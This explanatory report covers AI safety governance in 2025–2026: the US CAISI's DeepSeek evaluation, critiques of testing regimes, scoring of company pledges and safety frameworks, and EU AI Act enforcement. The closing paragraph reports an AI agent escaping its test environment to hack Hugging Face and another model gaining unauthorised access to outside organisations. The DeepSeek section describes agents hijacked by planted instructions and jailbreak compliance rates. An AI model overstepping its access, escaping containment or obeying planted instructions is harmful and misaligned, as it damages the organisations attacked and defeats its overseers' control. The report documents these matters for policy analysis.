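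Lutnick described the new center that evening as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MacKenzie, writing for a group that had campaigned for more government expertise on AI, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That was a fair description of the security testing, but it fits the rest of the mandate less well, because the center also speaks for American companies abroad and so has a reason to make them look good.

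### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's report on DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, was an early sign of the new priorities. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had surprised American rivals in January with R1, a capable open-weight model. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the testers did not need the company's consent.

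| What CAISI measured | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its way |
| Jailbreaks | That model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models |
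| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Popularity | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by almost 1,000 percent since January |

The hijacking result is the most useful to an ordinary business. An agent sorting a company's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger. An agent that obeys is dangerous even if everyone using it is honest. The jailbreak result is harder to apply, because a determined criminal can retrain any open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. It mainly concerns people who run the model as DeepSeek supplied it.

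Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates". The hijacking and jailbreak tests continued the security work of 2024, but the cost comparison and download figures have more to do with trade than with safety. Buyers can still learn from them, although the testing body had been told to promote one side and the numbers are now more than a year old.

### Why orders change faster than laws

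Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature. Repealing a statute takes majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A finished regulation is harder to undo than an executive order but easier than a statute. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive a challenge in court, a process that often takes a year or more. If the Commerce Department had completed its reporting rule, companies would probably have had to keep reporting for some time after January 2025.

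A memorandum of understanding is also easy to change, because it depends on the continuing consent of both parties. This helped the institute at first, because the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not need Biden's order and so outlived it. By May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, which reported the administration's return to pre-release testing. Axios also reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the job of CAISI director after four days.

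A Senate committee approved a bill in July 2024 to give the American institute a basis in law, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have given the institute duties that a commerce secretary could not change by press release. The British institute also has no statutory basis. Burnham could move it without asking Parliament, whereas a minister would need to amend the Online Safety Act to take online safety away from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

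Statutes also have weaknesses. A government can leave legal powers unused, as British ministers have done with the Crime and Policing Act. A statute can also make a bad rule hard to change. If Congress had written Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law, officials might have had to keep applying it after more efficient training methods had made it a poor guide to danger. In a common compromise, the law establishes the testing body and its right of access, and officials update the technical thresholds.

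### Paternalism and the competent adult

Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He made the argument about paternalism when discussing European internet laws, saying that stopping a predator from preying on a child online is very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

Most government tests fall on the permissible side of that line, because they concern weapons and cyberattacks that would hurt other people. Critics can call these tests useless or too expensive, but not paternalistic.

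The charge of paternalism fits better when a model refuses to discuss a risky diet, an illegal drug or an unpopular opinion with an adult. Companies write most of these rules themselves, partly to protect their reputations, but governments can encourage them through their testing. HarmBench, the public collection that the institutes drew on in 2024, includes requests for misinformation and harassment as well as for help with weapons. Misinformation can hurt other people, so there may be a non-paternalistic reason to refuse, but somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and Vance objects to giving the government that job.

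Even a filter meant to protect other people can block many harmless users. Suppose 10 million people ask a model about dangerous chemistry and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that stops 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 99 attackers and about 100,000 students, chemists and novelists, or roughly a thousand harmless users for each attacker. Blocking that many people may be justified to prevent a harm as severe as a nerve gas attack, but it would be absurd for one as minor as shoplifting.

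Both governments told their renamed institutes to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which weakened the argument that the programmes were paternalistic. That argument still applies to rules about what adults may ask or read. It would be sensible for testers to report refusals of harmless requests alongside failures to refuse dangerous ones, so that a company could not improve its score by making its model refuse both.

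### The cost of delay

Free-market writers have long argued that regulators notice the harm a new product causes but overlook the good lost by delaying it. Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that if governments base policy on worst cases, "best-case scenarios will never come about". He wanted experiments to be legal by default, with regulators stepping in once they had evidence of serious harm.

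This objection is stronger than the usual complaint about paperwork, because frontier models also help defenders, and holding one back can leave people less safe. The Cabinet Office says two British pilot projects using frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. If slow testing had kept those models from the defenders, some of those weaknesses would have stayed open for longer.

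The argument depends on how much damage a disaster would do and how long testing delays a launch, as an invented example shows. Suppose a two-week delay costs the public $200 million in lost benefits, and the test halves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The test prevents 0.0005 disasters on average, so it is worth doing only if the disaster would cost more than $400 billion. A pandemic could easily cost that much, but very few cyberattacks would. If the testers work while the company finishes its own checks, and the launch slips by only one day, the break-even figure falls to about $29 billion.

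Defenders of the programmes can point out that no delayed launch appears in the published record of 2024. Thierer's alternative also depends on being able to correct a mistake after it is discovered. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for a short delay before release is much stronger for open-weight models.

The objection becomes stronger as the number of testing bodies grows. A week of testing by one institute is a small burden, but five agencies asking for the same information in different formats could impose a large one without learning anything extra. American and British testers reduced this problem in 2024 by testing the same models together.

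### Advantage to large firms

In Paris, Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accusing some AI executives of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", with barriers that would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he had an interest in opposing such barriers, but safety rules can favour large companies. A safety report that takes ten people to write is a small burden for a company with thousands of employees, but it would occupy most of the staff at a company with twelve.

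Large companies may also influence the standards. The White House announced its first pledges with seven of them, and medium-sized firms complained that they were not invited to Bletchley. A company that takes part can steer officials towards tests that suit its own products. It may, for example, favour a rule that open-weight developers could not obey, such as a requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model.

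The programmes of 2023 to 2025, however, imposed few direct costs on small firms. The government pays for its own tests, and the American agreements of 2024 covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups had no duty to join. Biden's reporting rule applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, which excluded nearly every small developer at the time.

An indirect disadvantage is more likely. If banks and government departments prefer models that a state institute has tested, a small developer may lose sales because the institute has no time to test its model. Governments could prevent this by publishing tests that anyone can run. The objection would be much stronger against a compulsory licence, because a start-up that could not afford the process would have to close or sell to a larger rival.

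### Pressure on speech

Lutnick said in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example in the statement of censorship by the American institute, which had no power to compel companies. Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised in the same statement that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards.

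A better argument than Lutnick's is that government testing could influence what AI models tell people about politics. Millions of people get political information from a handful of these models. A government that tests them for bias has to decide what an unbiased answer would be, and a company that wants official goodwill may adjust its answers to match. Since this would happen without a law or an order, users might never find out and would have little to challenge in court.

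Will Duffield called this kind of informal pressure "jawboning" in *Jawboning against Speech* (2022), a study of social media for the Cato Institute. Officials jawbone when they threaten to use their powers against a company to get something they could not lawfully demand. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But this protection can be hard to use. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court dismissed a case about pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the officials' conduct to the harm they feared.

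The two evaluations published in 2024 give this charge little support, since neither scored political opinions. The later programme gives it more support. CAISI judged whether DeepSeek's answers matched Communist Party narratives, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Publishing a score for a foreign model puts little pressure on anyone's speech, but the purchasing order puts rather more, because a company stands to lose money if officials disagree with it about what is neutral.

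### Whether a company can refuse

Defenders of the programmes say that a company can always decline. Critics answer that a government's request is different from anyone else's because the government also buys software, investigates companies and writes laws. The White House fact sheet that announced the pledges in 2023 also said that an executive order was coming and that the administration would seek legislation. A company that refused to sign would have had reason to worry about how the order would treat it.

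Yet companies have refused, or at least failed to deliver, without obvious punishment. Three of the four leading developers had reportedly not given the British institute early access to their latest models by the spring of 2024. In December 2026, Reynolds worried that companies would withdraw from Britain. A British request seems fairly easy to turn down, mainly because the companies and most of their customers are elsewhere. An American company has more to lose from offending the US government than from offending the British one.

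Events after January 2025 are some of the best evidence on this point. The new administration had revoked the compulsory reporting rule and made clear that it disliked regulation, so the threat of regulation behind the requests had weakened considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless kept their agreements. They may have found the tests useful, wanted government contracts, or expected another change of government in a few years. Their decision is evidence that fear of regulation was not the only thing keeping them in the programme, but it does not show that they felt free to leave.

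Whether a company gives in to informal pressure also depends on what the government asks for. Changing how a chatbot answers a political question costs very little, so a hint may be enough. Delaying a flagship model by two months could cost a great deal, so the company is much more likely to resist. Informal pressure may therefore work best on speech, where it does the most damage to liberty, and worst on dangerous releases, which were the reason for the programmes. Governments could reduce the damage to liberty by putting their requests in writing, publishing them unless secrecy is essential, and keeping the staff who test models separate from the officials who award contracts.

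## Checks on whether companies kept their promises, 2024 to 2026

The White House did not set up a system for checking whether companies kept the pledges it collected in 2023. Journalists, academics and campaigners checked instead, mostly by reading what the companies published. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

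In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from about the same time, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered bounties for reports of flaws but excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the testing pledge names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be a step towards self-copying. That may be a sensible substitute, but Meta had promised to test for self-copying.

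### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked the companies much more systematically. They answered their 30 yes-or-no questions for each of the 16 signatories, giving 480 answers in all. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and judged each company on its flagship model or system, such as o1 for OpenAI. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the questions evidently left a good deal to judgement.

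| When they signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 companies was 53 percent, although Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the abstract of the published version. No company passed every question. OpenAI failed five, including one on whether it reported its model's limitations. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

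| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Companies whose flagship models made no audio or images passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Most did some safety research, but only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
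| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government non-public information |
| Testing | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens understand AI |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

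The last row counts Palantir as failing. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks for protecting weights because, as far as they know, it doesn't develop frontier models. With those marks included, the average rises to 23 percent and only ten companies score zero. Automatic passes like this one inflated some totals. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from promises about weights, recordings and images that didn't apply to its business.

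The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership itself helped companies pass two questions about sharing information, but that explains at most 7 points of the roughly 33-point gap. The members are mostly large developers with staff to write safety documents, and the pledges were designed for companies like them.

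### One promise from text to score

As part of the third commitment, companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program". An insider threat is someone inside the company, such as an employee who might steal or leak the model weights. Wang and colleagues turned the promise into a score as follows:

1. They set a criterion. To pass, a company had to run a programme for detecting insider threats that covered its models or AI services.
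2. They collected the company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.
3. Anthropic's safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme as part of its security standard, so Anthropic scored 1.
4. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but nothing clearly showed that it used such a programme for its own AI systems, so Salesforce scored 0.
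5. Each answer counted for a third of the company's score on protecting weights and a thirtieth of its total.

Anthropic also passed the question on securing its weights but failed the one on limiting access to staff who needed them, so it scored 67 percent on the commitment. It was the only company to pass the insider question based on evidence.

The example shows that the check can be wrong in both directions. The companies promised a "robust" programme, but a company could pass by mentioning one in a policy, whether or not the programme would detect a theft. Salesforce may well use the tools it sells, but it would fail because it hadn't published that it does.

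### What the scores leave out

Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models. For the others, a company could keep its promises privately and still score zero. Companies can most easily defend secrecy about how they protect model weights, but at least one company passed each of the three questions on that subject, so some disclosure was evidently possible. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a company disclosed little, but weaker evidence that its security was poor.

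The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta received credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received full marks on bounties months after Stein-Perlman criticised its scheme. OpenAI may have improved the scheme in the meantime, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

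A bigger problem is that the study doesn't measure what companies would have done without the pledge. A company that passes 24 questions scores 80 percent whether the pledge led to four of those passes or none. OpenAI used outside experts before releasing GPT-4, which came out four months before the company signed. That kind of practice earns points even though the pledge didn't cause it.

Separating the two would have required scoring the same companies in early 2023. The reports that Wang and colleagues want companies to publish, perhaps six months after signing, would be a partial substitute. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments beside its actions. Such a page gives outsiders something specific to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate.

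### How many companies published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because the main promise was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes twelve that published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

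IBM only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, and the number was the same in early 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues updated their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard with evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and its reviewers urged Mistral to publish one. The scorecard didn't cover the other four companies without a framework, so the total may have risen slightly.

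Mistral objected to the scorecard in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It argued that the method penalised open-weight developers, whose customers can choose the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had promised, especially since Meta had also released open-weight models and did publish one.

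### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They rated each framework on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, so Anthropic's group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent gave it 34 percent overall.

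Anthropic scored highest, just ahead of OpenAI at 33 percent. They were followed by G42 (24 percent), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and Nvidia (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). SaferAI, which conducted the study, disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

These scores are very low, but the standard was deliberately demanding, and older industries took decades to reach it. A fairer comparison is with what some AI companies had already agreed to do. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent, three times the median.

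| Group of criteria | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where a company could copy methods that banks and nuclear operators already use. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for the framework, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audits. Even the combined best practices scored poorly on deciding how much risk is acceptable, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it.

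The few numbers that companies gave are hard to use as a check on their promises. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI put its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither stated how likely such a disaster would have to be before it counted as unacceptable. A one-in-ten chance calls for a very different response than a one-in-a-billion chance, and an outsider can't tell from either framework what odds the company would accept. No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

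Companies also kept broad discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about a pause. OpenAI's leaders could accept the remaining risk themselves and make decisions without the company's safety advisory group. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

Several frameworks tied a company's standards to those of its competitors. Meta's most serious threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger.

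This can be sensible for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already use an equally dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

When every company has the same clause, each can lower its standard in response to another. Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary hacking model, promises to block 99 percent of requests for attacks unless a rival's protections are weaker. A rival then releases a similar model that blocks 90 percent, so Heron's company lowers its own standard to 90. If another rival drops to 80, both companies can lower theirs to 80 as well. Each would still be keeping its promise, but the share of requests that get through would have doubled from 10 to 20 percent.

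### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks and noted Anthropic's February 2026 revision. The table shows some of the old wording beside the new.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: when AI speeds up AI research dangerously | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
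| Google DeepMind: revising the argument that a model is safe | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it done | It "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI: warning law enforcement | A commitment to do so "immediately" | "we may notify" |
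| Anthropic: stopping if a model is too dangerous | A commitment not to train or deploy it without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |

The small change in wording in the first row can matter a lot. Under Google DeepMind's earlier wording, a model that doubled the 2020–2024 pace of research would clearly have crossed the threshold. The later wording has no number and no fixed baseline. If research is already moving twice as fast when Google DeepMind tests a model, the company could use that faster pace as the baseline and conclude that little has changed.

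Google DeepMind's updated framework also covers more than its predecessor, including manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company, which the Future of Life Institute counted as progress. Some of the wording may have become vaguer because the original thresholds turned out to be badly chosen, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified the changes. That is a failing even if the changes were sound, because the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly.

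The xAI case is more troubling because of the order of events. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's performance on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. A draft isn't a binding promise, and xAI may have had good reasons for dropping the thresholds, but it gave outsiders no way to check those reasons.

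Anthropic retreated further but was much more open about it. Version 3.0 of its framework removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and the company published a long explanation alongside it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic in 2026 supports having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that outsiders can verify. The clause about competitors in the framework's previous version already contained part of this reasoning.

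The reasoning has some force, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. But each company had promised individually at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous, and the promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did. A pause that requires Chinese and American companies to stop at the same time is far less likely to happen.

Frequent revisions also make it harder to check whether a company followed its framework for a particular model, because the checker first has to establish which version applied at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

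### A second opinion from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published its scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability evaluations to whistleblower protection. The table compares some of the grades with findings from the earlier studies by Wang and colleagues and by Stelling and colleagues.

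| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The three studies all ranked OpenAI and Anthropic highest despite using different methods, so that result is probably sound. Their rankings of Google DeepMind and Meta differ because they measured different things. Meta's framework had firmer wording, but Google DeepMind did better when reviewers also considered its research and testing. A company's published policy is evidently an unreliable guide to its other practices.

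The new scorecard's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and accused them of "moving goalposts". OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities.

The grades warrant caution. Axios pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. Another indicator records whether their staff and leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which measures agreement with campaigners more than safety practice.

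The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may have scored higher because they provided more information, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions. Either way, a low grade for a company that did not answer partly reflects its silence, as in the White House study.

### Whether the pledges were ineffective

The criticism that voluntary commitments are ineffective is strongest for the promises that would burden companies most. Every White House signatory described what its models could do, which also helped advertise them. Few showed that they protected their model weights, and the leading developers backed away from their promises to stop. Axios judged that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

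Defenders of the pledges told Transformer in 2024 that the pledges were a good first step, because companies could act faster than legislators, and policymakers could see prototypes of future rules in use. The safety frameworks support this argument fairly well. Apart from leaders such as Anthropic and OpenAI, most signatories had published nothing similar before the Seoul summit, and within two years twelve had a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign at Seoul, still had none.

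This is better evidence of changed conduct than the White House scores because it compares the same companies before and after they signed. It isn't conclusive, since companies that were already willing to publish may have been more likely to sign, and some may have published because of pressure from customers or expected laws. Eight of the twenty failed to deliver what they had promised, so signing wasn't enough to make a company publish.

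Promises to share information are harder to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models. The White House pledges may have helped lead to this agreement. In February 2026 the forum reported that its members had shared such information, but according to the Future of Life Institute it didn't specify which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident they had reported. Outsiders can't tell whether the sharing is preventing attacks or achieving very little.

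The three studies show that pledges changed what companies published, but offer much less evidence that pledges changed decisions about releasing models. None of the studies measured whether the world became safer. The change in publishing was modest but useful, because California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both now require safety frameworks. Without the voluntary versions, lawmakers would have had to invent the format and guess which parts were workable.

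However, if a law that builds on these documents can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1 percent than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, but they need enough expertise to choose those requirements well.

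## Pledges backed by law in Europe and the United States, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the European Union, California and New York attached legal duties to the safety frameworks that companies had been publishing voluntarily. The American laws mainly require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. European officials can also judge whether a developer is managing its risks well enough. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer and take the model off the market.

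### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, but only in broad terms. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

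The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs and follows the code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance another way.

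The Commission has given companies other reasons to sign the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, officials must take a company's commitments under the code into account when they set a fine.

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic signed too. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

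Meta refused to sign the code at all, which suggests that companies could resist the pressure to do so. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go further in some details. For example, the Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, but does not require outside evaluators, as the code generally does. The US government also objected, and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

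### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory must write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The text of the code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says what has to be in it:

- levels of risk for each danger, with reasons for choosing them and the safeguards that each level would require
- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests
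- an estimate of when the company expects a model to reach the next level of risk
- who in the company is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary hacking model, has signed. Before it releases Heron in Europe, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the launch and report what it did to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

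The code also has a stricter requirement for outside testing than the Seoul commitments, which let a company explain that no outsiders were involved. It requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). There are exceptions, including one for a company that has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

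When a company changes its framework, it must record how and why. That rule would have made it easier to judge the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

The company still chooses its own levels of risk and makes the first decision about whether Heron is safe enough, but it has to give reasons to a regulator that can reject them. Departing from the code isn't itself illegal, because the legal duties come from the Act. However, a signatory that does so loses its easiest way of proving compliance.

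### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can first request documents and information from a company. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

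These powers go well beyond the voluntary access agreements. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may get the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing, so that the company can't adapt its answers to their questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act.

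Unlike Britain's institute, Heron's European testers could require access to the version without safeguards and set a deadline for it. However, the law does not require the AI Office to test every new model before release, so the office could easily learn about Heron's abilities only after the launch.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model.

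Staffing may limit how often the AI Office uses these powers. It had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for that unit. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, and probably will need to if it wants a small staff to focus on the most dangerous models.

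### The first months of enforcement

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027. But its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

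The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials had asked some leading developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They also asked how much access outside testers got and what companies did with the testers' recommendations. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

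In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

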